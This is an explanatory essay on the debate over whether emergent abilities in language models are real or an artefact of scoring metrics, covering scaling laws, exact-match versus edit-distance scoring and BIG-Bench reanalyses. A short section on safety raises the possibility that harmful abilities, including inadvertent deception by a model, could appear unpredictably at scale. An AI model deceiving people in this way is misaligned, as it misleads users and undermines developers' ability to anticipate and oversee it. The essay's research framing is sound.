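# The dispute over whether emergent abilities of language models are a mirage, and what outsiders could test without frontier access

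## The 2022 claim that some abilities appear suddenly with scale

An emergent ability is one that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. In 2022, researchers, most of them at Google and DeepMind, collected dozens of reported cases and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023, three Stanford researchers replied that many of the jumps in performance came from how people had scored the models' answers.

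### Models, scale and loss

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the models in this dispute have between two million and 540 billion of them. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six FLOPs per parameter for every token of training text. By that rule, OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, took roughly 3×10²³ FLOPs.

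"Scale" here means either parameter count or training compute. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built and trained in much the same way. Within a family, parameter count and training compute usually rise together, because many developers train every size on about the same amount of text.

Training pushes a model to put high probability on the token that actually comes next. Cross-entropy loss measures how well it does this. For each token, take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one, flip the sign, and average over the text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, at one quarter the loss is 1.39, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls along a power law:

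L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. The loss follows similar laws for training data and compute, as long as none of the three limits the benefit of increasing the others. On a graph with logarithmic axes, these laws are straight lines, some extending over seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few cheap models, fit a line to their losses, and extend it to estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it.

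The loss is an average over all sorts of text, but people usually want a model for particular tasks, such as translating a sentence or adding up a column of figures. Researchers measure performance on such tasks with benchmarks. A benchmark is a collection of questions with known answers, together with a metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. One common metric is exact string match, which gives a point only if the whole answer equals the target. Multiple-choice tests give a point if the model puts its highest probability on the right option, so guessing among four options earns 25% on average. Two benchmarks come up constantly in this dispute. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has questions in 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks, including recovering a word from its scrambled letters and answering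 questions in Persian.

Testers usually give a model such a task through few-shot prompting, which became popular with GPT-3 and which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) called few-shot learning. The tester writes solved examples into the model's input, typically between 10 and 100 in that paper's experiments, and then adds a new question for the model to complete. The model's parameters don't change. Because nobody has trained the model on that particular task, success looks like something it learned from its general training, which is a large part of why people took notice when such successes appeared suddenly.

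### Two earlier reports

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, starting at 125 million parameters. Brown and colleagues saw fairly smooth improvement from one size to the next on most tasks, but arithmetic was an exception. They wrote ten arithmetic tests, drew 2,000 random problems for each, and accepted only exactly correct answers. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time and scored under 10% on everything else. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction, but only about 25% on four-digit problems and about 10% on five-digit ones. Memorization is unlikely to explain these scores, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems, and the model's mistakes often looked like a forgotten carry.

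Brown and colleagues correctly called this a significant jump. But OpenAI's series had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the graph doesn't show whether accuracy rose suddenly or steadily between those sizes.

Two years later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic drew on results of this kind in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) to argue that large models combine a predictable overall loss with unpredictable specific capabilities. They reused the GPT-3 arithmetic results, in which accuracy on three-digit addition stays under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, then reaches 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. They added DeepMind's model Gopher, whose versions below 6 billion parameters score under 30% on MMLU while the 280-billion version scores 60%. Their last example, much less dramatic than the other two,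 came from Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude.

A model's average loss can fall smoothly with scale even when its performance on particular tasks jumps. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely moves. This shows that such jumps are possible but doesn't explain what causes them, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear when and why they happen.

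### The definition and the evidence for it

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." On a graph of score against scale, the score for such an ability stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. They compared this to a phase transition in physics and traced the general idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". That November, Wei and Tay (2022) presented the same contrast to a wider readership in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*.

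Wei and colleagues concluded from their definition that nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This is true when the extrapolation uses a score that is at chance for every small model, because extending the line gives chance for every large model too. The definition doesn't rule out that some other measurement on the same small models might have shown signs of the ability, and it doesn't specify how steep the rise must be. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which disputed the claim, took sharpness and unpredictability to be the two defining properties of emergent abilities. That is a fair reading of the graphs and the talk of phase transitions, but it is stricter than the one-sentence definition.

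Wei and colleagues surveyed published results and trained no new models. They showed results for eight few-shot tasks across five model families: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Outsiders could query only GPT-3. The first example is a BIG-Bench arithmetic task that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Both GPT-3 and LaMDA stay close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3 then rises above chance at about 2×10²² FLOPs, with 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA at about 10²³ FLOPs, with 68 billion. LaMDA therefore needed about five times as much compute, which suggests that the threshold depends on more than the task.

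On MMLU, models from the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families trained with around 10²² FLOPs or less do no better than guessing on average across all subjects. At 3 to 5×10²³ FLOPs (here, 70 to 280 billion parameters), all three families score far above chance. Wei and colleagues found this striking because the test covers so many subjects. They suggested that a model without access to outside documents may need to pass a size threshold like this to answer knowledge questions across many fields.

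Wei and colleagues' best example of unpredictability is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Chance is 50%, and Brown and colleagues had reported 49.4% for the largest GPT-3 after trying several phrasings of the task. According to Wei and colleagues, Brown's team suspected that the model's design or training objective was the problem, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also did no better than chance. Then PaLM, which shares GPT-3's basic design, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5×10²⁴ FLOPs. The GPT-3 results had given people good reason in 2020 to think, wrongly, that size alone would not help with this task.

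The closer together a family's model sizes are, the more an example can show about how suddenly an ability appears. For each example, the table below lists the smallest model that Wei and colleagues report as above chance and the next smaller model in the same family. The last column is the ratio of the two sizes.

| Task | Family | Next smaller model | First size above chance | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
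| Three-digit sums, two-digit products | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | about 2 |
| Three-digit sums, two-digit products | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | about 2 |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | about 13 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | about 10 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | about 39 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | about 9 |

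For arithmetic, the models are close together in size, and scores rise above zero within a narrow range of sizes. The Gopher result on MMLU rests on two models that differ in size by a factor of almost forty, so a steady climb between them would look the same on the graph as a sudden leap. Such a result can meet the definition of emergence and still be poor evidence that the ability appeared suddenly.

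Wei and colleagues also extended the term to techniques that help only above a certain model size. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show intermediate steps before the final answer, beat ordinary prompting only at around 10²³ FLOPs, or about 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions (further training on many tasks phrased as requests) made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. The threshold was much lower for eight-digit addition, where training a model to write out its working helped from 40 million parameters upward.

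On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Better training data or differences in architecture might explain this, but nobody had run the experiment that would separate the two because it would cost too much. Wei and colleagues therefore did not claim that any ability requires a particular scale, and they expected later work to bring some abilities within reach of smaller models.

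The number of claimed cases grew quickly. Jason Wei, the paper's first author, published a list on his website, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which covers 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, 7 tasks from other papers and 12 prompting techniques. The abilities on 25 of the BIG-Bench tasks appear only with the largest PaLM, and those on 44 of the MMLU subjects only with the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The total overstates how much independent evidence there was, because the 51 MMLU entries all come from one benchmark, one model family and one way of scoring.

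The BIG-Bench entries rest on the judgment of two of the 2022 paper's authors, who went through 210 tasks by hand and agreed on which to call emergent. They acknowledged that "near-random" has no objective boundary. About 40 tasks were left unclassified, some because they had too few questions to give a steady score, and more than 50 others were classified as improving smoothly with model size, including several versions of simple arithmetic. The two found no clear trend in which types of task showed emergence.

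### Why the claim mattered for safety

The claim concerned people outside the field mainly because harmful abilities, and not just arithmetic and word puzzles, might appear suddenly. A developer can test a small model before training a large one, and would like a clean result to give some assurance about the large one. It gives little assurance if abilities can appear without any sign in smaller models. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues said that their own examples were harmless, but that harmful capabilities might appear at scale in the same way and be hard to anticipate. Wei and colleagues named some candidates, including inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content, and Wei's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* listed as an open question whether new risks might emerge that exist only in future models. Schaeffer and colleagues described the stakes in similar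 terms before arguing that the evidence did not hold up. The worry was an inference by analogy, since the 2022 examples did not include a dangerous ability that had appeared this way. It was still serious, because a developer who waited for such an example would see it only after training the model.

### What the claimants knew about the scoring

*Beyond the Imitation Game*, the 2022 paper by Srivastava and colleagues that introduced BIG-Bench, suggested before the Stanford critique that the metric might be partly responsible for the jumps. As Schaeffer and colleagues recount, the BIG-Bench researchers noticed that accuracy on a task could look sharp and unpredictable while cross-entropy on the same task did not.

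Wei and colleagues acknowledged in their own discussion that exact string match on a long answer "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence." A model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero, the same as one that writes nonsense. They thought this explanation was incomplete at best, for two reasons. A jump in correct final answers does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps should also rise above chance. And many of the emergent tasks, including MMLU and Word in Context, ask the model to choose among given options, so there is no long string to get entirely right. The second reason is stronger, and the critics would need a separate answer to it.

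They also plotted the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers next to the usual score for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence. They set out beforehand that if the loss was flat wherever the score was flat, the small models were not improving, and that if the loss fell there, the models were improving in a way the score didn't measure. On all six tasks, models trained with less than about 10²² FLOPs scored near chance, but their loss fell as training compute increased.

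On the three tasks where the model writes its own answer, the loss did not improve entirely smoothly, because its curve bends at about the model size where the score starts to rise sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one. Wei and colleagues attributed this to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities, which lowers the average loss on every option. The losses for right and wrong options diverged only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose there. A falling loss on the correct option is therefore weaker evidence of hidden progress than it first seems, since part of the smooth improvement on these tasks apparently had little to do with telling right answers from wrong ones.

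"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also rescored three of the written-answer tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench supplied, including several that give partial credit for answers close to the target. The jumps remained under every metric. The paper left out word unscrambling and one other task, arguing that only an exact match makes sense for them.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the metrics could mask real improvement in small models, but they still counted the tasks as emergent. This is consistent with their definition if "present" means present in the score. It fits less well with the idea that small models lack the ability entirely, since something relevant to the task was plainly changing in most of them. Wei and colleagues defended their view on practical grounds, arguing that the falling loss did not explain why the scores jumped and that nobody had found a way to use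 it to predict the scale at which they would.

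## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

Wei and colleagues had left open why scores jump while the loss on the same answers falls. Schaeffer and colleagues answered with a short mathematical argument showing that the score can jump even when each larger model is only slightly better than the last.

### From the loss to the score

Suppose that within a model family, the loss per token of the answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

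loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss falls as N grows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law of the same form to ordinary text. Schaeffer and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, and another smooth decline would work equally well.

Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives p, the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

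As N grows, p climbs toward 1. The per-token error rate is 1 − p.

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long (L stands for length from here on, not loss). To score a point under exact string match, the model has to get every token right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

accuracy ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. On average, it is roughly the number of wrong tokens:

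token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

Schaeffer and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because extra or missing tokens add to the count. But the count can be lower when the answer is shifted. For example, turning 23451 into 12345 takes only two edits, even though every digit is in the wrong place.

The table below shows an example with a five-token answer. The model sizes assume that α = −0.8 and that p = 0.3 at 1 billion parameters.

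| Parameters | Loss per token | p | Accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.20 | 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 2 billion | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 4.6 billion | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 21 billion | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 99 billion | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

Between 1 and 2 billion parameters, the model gets one more token right on average, and exact-match accuracy rises by about 3 percentage points. Between 4.6 and 21 billion, it also gets one more token right, but accuracy rises by 42 points. The gains differ because exact string match is a nonlinear metric. Raising p, the probability of getting each token right, by one percentage point adds 0.04 points of accuracy near p = 0.3 and more than 3 near p = 0.9. Token edit distance is linear, so the same increase in p always removes 0.05 wrong tokens on average.

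The effect grows with the length of the answer. With one token, accuracy is p. With 20 tokens, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time gives a fully correct answer 12% of the time. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the same multiplication applies to skills. If a task requires several skills at once and each improves smoothly, performance on the whole task can still look emergent.

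Some metrics that give partial credit are also nonlinear, including BLEU and ROUGE, under which Wei and colleagues still saw jumps. Both compare words and phrases in the output with those in the target. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell steeply when the per-token error rate rose from about 0.05 to 0.1. BLEU multiplies together its scores for matching runs of one, two, three and four words, so a three-word answer that matches the target exactly can score zero because it contains no run of four. A jump under BLEU is therefore weak evidence that something other than the metric caused it. This argument doesn't cover BLEURT, another metric in the same comparison, which uses a trained model to rate the answer.

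### Too few questions and too few models

A test can't show a difference in accuracy smaller than one question, so a 100-question test has a resolution of one percentage point. The 1-billion-parameter model in the table has a true accuracy of about 0.24%, so the chance that it gets all 100 questions wrong is (1 − 0.0024)^100, or about 78%. The tester would report a score of zero, and readers would probably conclude that the model can't do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to estimating how often a coin lands heads from a single flip, which can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%.

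The tester would need about 1,230 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer from this model. If the answers were ten tokens long, the tester would need about 170,000 questions to expect one correct answer. Scoring by token requires much less data. The original 100 answers contain 500 tokens, of which the model gets about 150 right, which is enough to estimate p to within a few percentage points.

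Wide gaps between model sizes, like the one in the Gopher results on MMLU, can mislead in a similar way. If the developer had trained only the models with 1, 2 and 99 billion parameters, accuracy would go from 0.2% to 3% to 86%, and the graph would show a sudden jump. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the choice of metric, low resolution among small models and sparse sampling of large ones can together fully explain a sharp and unpredictable jump. The mathematics shows that these factors are sufficient to produce a jump, but not whether they produced any particular one.

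### Why short answers can jump too

For multiple-choice tasks, which don't require the model to get a long string right, the critics attribute the jump to how the options are ranked. The usual metric, multiple choice grade, depends only on which option gets the highest probability. A model can therefore improve for a long time without any change in its grade, until the correct option becomes the most probable.

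Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later set out the calculation step by step in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The tester takes the probability the model gives each answer option, out of everything it could write next, and divides it by the total for all the options so that they add up to one. The model scores 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 if it doesn't. If the correct option ends up with 0.4, the model scores 1 when the other three options have 0.2 each, but 0 when one of them has 0.6.

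In a hypothetical example, four models of increasing size answer the same multiple-choice question. They assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to the correct option, and 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to the strongest wrong one. The other two options stay at 0.15 each. If a model scores 1 when the correct option is its most probable and 0 otherwise, the grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1, although the correct option's probability rises by 0.1 at every step.

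The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves. It is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The four models score 0.94, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.34. The improvement between the two smallest models is visible, and the score doesn't jump when the correct option becomes the most probable. The score still depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option 0.4 scores 0.48 if it spreads the rest evenly over three wrong options and 0.72 if it puts the rest on one.

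This explains a jump on a single question, but a benchmark averages over many. If the correct option takes the lead at different model sizes on different questions, the average will rise gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which the score is the probability that some underlying quantity exceeds a threshold. Here the quantity is the correct option's lead over its strongest rival, and the threshold is zero. Suppose the lead roughly follows a bell curve across questions, and its average rises from −0.1 to 0.1 as models grow. Accuracy then rises from 2% to 98% if the standard deviation is 0.05, but only from 42% to 58% if it is 0.5.

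The metric therefore produces a sharp jump on a whole benchmark only if many questions flip at about the same scale. That could happen because the questions are alike or because they all depend on something the model has just learned. For this reason, the critics' explanation seems weaker for multiple-choice tests than for exact string match.

### What the argument assumes

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that two of the assumptions behind p^L are false. Tokens are not independent, since one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong, and the error rate is not constant. They also concede that one step in the derivation is not rigorous. They defend the formula by arguing that its curves resemble the published ones.

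These assumptions can change the numbers a lot. If a model always gets either all five tokens right or all five wrong, its accuracy at p = 0.3 is 30%, rather than the 0.2% the formula gives. Or suppose p is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half. The average loss is the same as for a model with p = 0.3 throughout, but accuracy is again about 30%. In both cases the small model does much better than the formula predicts, which makes the later jump smaller. So the formula probably exaggerates how much of a jump comes from the metric, at least when mistakes cluster like this.

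The more important assumption is that the loss on the task itself falls smoothly. If the loss on addition problems suddenly dropped at 10 billion parameters, p and token edit distance would both jump there, so changing the metric would not remove the jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues cite scaling laws as a reason to expect a smooth decline. But *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) defines scaling laws in terms of the expected loss on language in general, so they need not hold for addition problems. A smooth average can even consist entirely of abrupt changes. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. The average loss followed a power law even though the networks learned each puzzle abruptly, at its own scale. Real language models look more mixed. Later experiments, including those in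 *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the models' progress on single tokens or tasks is abrupt.

The scaling laws for text are also far too shallow to produce the jumps. The table above used an α of −0.8, about ten times as steep as the −0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. At their rate, a model with 100 times as many parameters has only about 30% less loss. That would raise a p of 0.3 to 0.43, and accuracy on a five-token answer from 0.2% to 1.4%.

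GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If accuracy is p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer, the loss per token must have fallen by a factor of about 11, whatever the value of L. The scaling law for average text predicts a factor of 1.2. If the formula is even roughly right, loss therefore fell much faster on arithmetic than on average text, but only measurements on arithmetic can show whether it fell smoothly.

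### Continuity, sharpness and predictability

Both sides of the dispute talk about "smooth" and "sudden" improvement, and it helps to separate three properties that these words cover.

A curve is continuous if a small enough increase in scale always changes the score only slightly. The formula p^L is continuous for any answer length, so exact string match doesn't create a break in the expected score, however steep the curve gets. Experiments can't settle whether a real curve is continuous, because developers train only a few model sizes and anyone can draw a continuous line through a few points.

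A rise is sharp when most of it happens within a short range of scale. Sharpness is a matter of degree, and it depends on the graph's axis as well as the metric. In the table, the climb from 17% to 59% takes up a third of the distance between the smallest and largest models on a logarithmic axis, but only a sixth on a linear one. The curve can be sharp even with a continuous metric. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found emergence on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, using a continuous metric based on the model's probabilities.

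A larger model's score is predictable if someone who had only the smaller models could have forecast it. That depends on what the forecaster knows and measures. The accuracy column in the table rises sharply, but a developer who knew that the loss follows a power law could measure it at 1 and 2 billion parameters, extrapolate, and correctly forecast 59% accuracy at 21 billion. The estimate of p would have to be precise, because values from 0.85 to 0.95 give accuracies from 44% to 77%.

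A continuous score can also be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tracked individual questions across five model families. On ARC Challenge, one of their twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, the log probability of the correct answer correlated with training compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options. The Brier score, which is also continuous, did not restore the correlation, because the probabilities of the wrong options still fluctuated as models grew.

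For safety, predictability matters most, and a smooth metric helps with it only if forecasters can find that metric in time. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), Boaz Barak describes an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, while the probability of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Barak agrees that many abrupt curves become smooth under a different metric, but he points out that for many real tasks nobody knows beforehand how to break the task into parts that improve predictably. A developer might therefore forecast the next model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it will solve. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a related worry that researchers may identify the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump.

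## The 2023 reanalysis of GPT-3, BIG-Bench and small vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether metrics had caused the published jumps. They rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems, searched the published BIG-Bench results for patterns, and tried to create jumps in small networks that process images. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

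### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that outsiders could query in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They call these models the InstructGPT/GPT-3 family, because OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The researchers asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

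They reasoned that if the metric causes the jump, three things should follow. Scoring the same answers by token edit distance should give a smooth curve. With enough test questions, even the small models should get some answers exactly right. Exact-match accuracy should shrink by roughly the same factor with each extra digit in the answer, while token edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

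All three predictions held. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly from each model to the next. They then generated more test questions and found that all four models scored above chance on both tasks, with accuracy rising steadily. Accuracy also fell with answer length about as fast as the formula p^L predicts.

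Rescoring keeps the models, prompts and answers the same, so only the scoring can explain the difference between the two curves. For these two tasks, the study shows that exact-match accuracy hid improvement among the smaller models.

It is less clear how much of that improvement was in arithmetic. When two four-digit numbers have a five-digit sum, the first digit is always 1. A model that has learned only to write five digits starting with 1, and picks the other four at random, gets 1.4 digits right on average. Counting each digit as a token, its answers are then on average at most 3.6 edits from the target, compared with five for an empty answer. A model could therefore get 1.4 edits closer to the target by learning what an answer looks like, without being able to add.

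Scoring above chance is also a low bar on this task. The most common sum of two four-digit numbers is 10,999, and someone who gave that answer every time would be right once in 9,000 problems. A model that solved one problem in 1,000 would do nine times better but still be far too unreliable to use as a calculator. The larger test sets do show that small models had some ability at the task, even though a score of zero would suggest they had none. But someone who counts an ability as present only when a model can use it reliably could accept this result and still say that the ability appeared only in larger models.

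The result on answer length is weaker evidence than the rescoring. Longer sums usually involve bigger numbers and more carrying, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from harder problems.

Four models are also very few for judging how smooth a curve is. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. In the 2022 evidence, GPT-3 first rose above chance on a similar arithmetic task at 13 billion parameters, which is inside this gap. The rescored results show that the models below the gap were improving, but not whether token edit distance fell steadily or suddenly between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

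Schaeffer and colleagues call the improvement predictable after rescoring, but none of their three predictions was a forecast of the largest model's score from those of the three smaller models. Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match scores.

The study also tests only one model family on two tasks, both of which require the model to write its own answer. It therefore doesn't provide direct evidence about MMLU or Word in Context, where the model chooses among given options.

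### Searching BIG-Bench for jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they used published scores for model families other than GPT-3. They treated each combination of task, metric and model family as one curve of score against scale. They argued that a real jump in ability should appear under every reasonable metric, whereas jumps created by the metric should cluster under a few nonlinear or discontinuous metrics, whatever the task or model family.

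To find possible jumps automatically, they used a formula from the BIG-Bench researchers called the emergence score:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. The sign is positive if the best-scoring model is larger than the worst-scoring one, and negative if it is smaller. The denominator uses the median, so a single huge step hardly affects it. The result is therefore large when most steps are tiny and one is very big.

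If five models score 0, 0.01, 0, 0.02 and 0.45, the squared differences between consecutive scores are 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.1849. Their median is 0.00025, which has a square root of about 0.016. Dividing the range of 0.45 by this square root gives an emergence score of about 28. If the models instead score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, every difference is 0.1 and the emergence score is 4.

Other curves give less sensible results:

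| Scores, smallest to largest model | Description | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 0, 0.02, 0.45 | flat, then a jump | 28 |
| 0, 0.001, 0, 0.002, 0.045 | the same shape at a tenth of the height | 28 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | steady rise | 4 |
| 0.002, 0.03, 0.17, 0.59, 0.86 | exact match on a five-token answer, from the formula p^L | 4 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4 | steady rise, three models | 2 |
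| 0, 0.01, 0.45 | flat, then a jump, three models | 1.4 |

The second curve never gets above 5%, but its emergence score is as high as the first curve's. The fourth, the kind of curve that the critics blame on the metric, scores no higher than a straight line. With only three models, a sudden jump scores lower than a steady rise, because the median of two squared steps is their average. PaLM, which accounts for 42 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks on Wei's list of emergent abilities, has only three sizes. The formula uses the models' sizes only to put them in order, so a rise between two models gets the same score whether the larger is twice or forty times as big.

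BIG-Bench uses 39 preferred metrics, which are the ones its tasks name as their main metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues found high emergence scores under at most five of them, including exact string match, multiple choice grade and ROUGE-L-Sum. They acknowledged that a high score only suggests emergence, so they also used Wei's hand-made list of 67 emergent tasks. The tasks on that list fell under only four preferred metrics, and multiple choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92% of the cases, or 62 tasks if each task counts once.

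### How common the two metrics are

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics. If 92% of all tasks used them, we would expect 92% of emergent tasks to use them even if the metric made no difference.

Two studies that used BIG-Bench for other purposes give partial counts. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected BIG-Bench's published results to see how well one could predict a model's score from its other scores. Each record gives one model's score on one task with a given number of solved examples in the prompt. Of the records left after earlier filtering, they kept the 93% whose preferred metric was multiple choice grade, exact string match or ROUGE-L-Sum. The first two metrics therefore cover at most 93% of the records left after that earlier filtering.

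*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) counts tasks instead of records. It started with 212 BIG-Bench tasks and dropped, among others, those that were split into subtasks, had fewer than 150 examples or lacked a baseline score. Of the 67 tasks left, 57 (85%) used multiple choice or exact match.

Neither count covers the whole benchmark. The first includes a third metric and gives more weight to tasks with many records, and the second leaves out about two thirds of the tasks. But both suggest that the two metrics are so common in BIG-Bench that they would account for most emergent tasks even if they did not cause the jumps. The 92% figure alone is therefore weak evidence that the metrics cause them.

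It is fairer to compare Wei's list with those 67 filtered tasks. His list also happens to contain 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 30 of which are in the filtered set.

| Metric | Tasks in the filtered set | On Wei's list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | 57 | 29 | 51% |
| Any other | 10 | 1 | 10% |

So tasks with the two suspect metrics were about five times as likely to be on the list. Ten tasks drawn at random from the 67 would include so few emergent ones only about 2% of the time. This supports the critics better than their own 92% figure does, although it depends on just ten tasks.

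But the difference may not come from the metric. The ten tasks include holding a conversation and translating questions into database queries, which differ from multiple-choice questions in much more than their scoring. On three of the ten, no model in the 2022 survey beat chance, so there was no rise for any metric to distort. Wei's list also includes tasks and models but no metrics. The critics' tally groups the tasks by preferred metric, so it doesn't show how results on the same task would change under a different metric.

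The finding that at most five of 39 metrics show jumps has a similar weakness. In Ye and colleagues' data, the metrics they excluded together accounted for 7% of the records, so most of them had few chances to show a jump. Several, such as "fairness" and "gender_bias_score", measure bias, which isn't an ability.

The model families weren't all tested on the same tasks, either. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, reports results for only 62 BIG-Bench tasks, all of them multiple choice, so any jump in those results could only be on a multiple-choice task.

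Schaeffer and colleagues reply in advance to part of this objection by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task under several metrics, so jumps that appear under only a few metrics must be absent under the others. This is a better argument than the tally because it compares metrics on the same task. But when the researchers who claimed emergence in 2022 rescored three written-answer tasks under every metric BIG-Bench supplied, they saw jumps under all of the metrics, although some of those were nonlinear too.

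### How many jumps could be luck

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some of the jumps may be flukes, because in any large enough set of noisy curves, a few will seem to leap upward by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. They count at least 220 BIG-Bench tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and put the total at around a million combinations, but 220 × 40 × 10 is 88,000. Their May 2023 preprint contains the same mistake.

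Even 88,000 is probably far too high, because 39 is the number of preferred metrics across all of BIG-Bench, and no single task uses close to that many. Ye and colleagues used one preferred metric per task and found usable results for six model families. With 220 tasks, that would make at most 1,320 curves.

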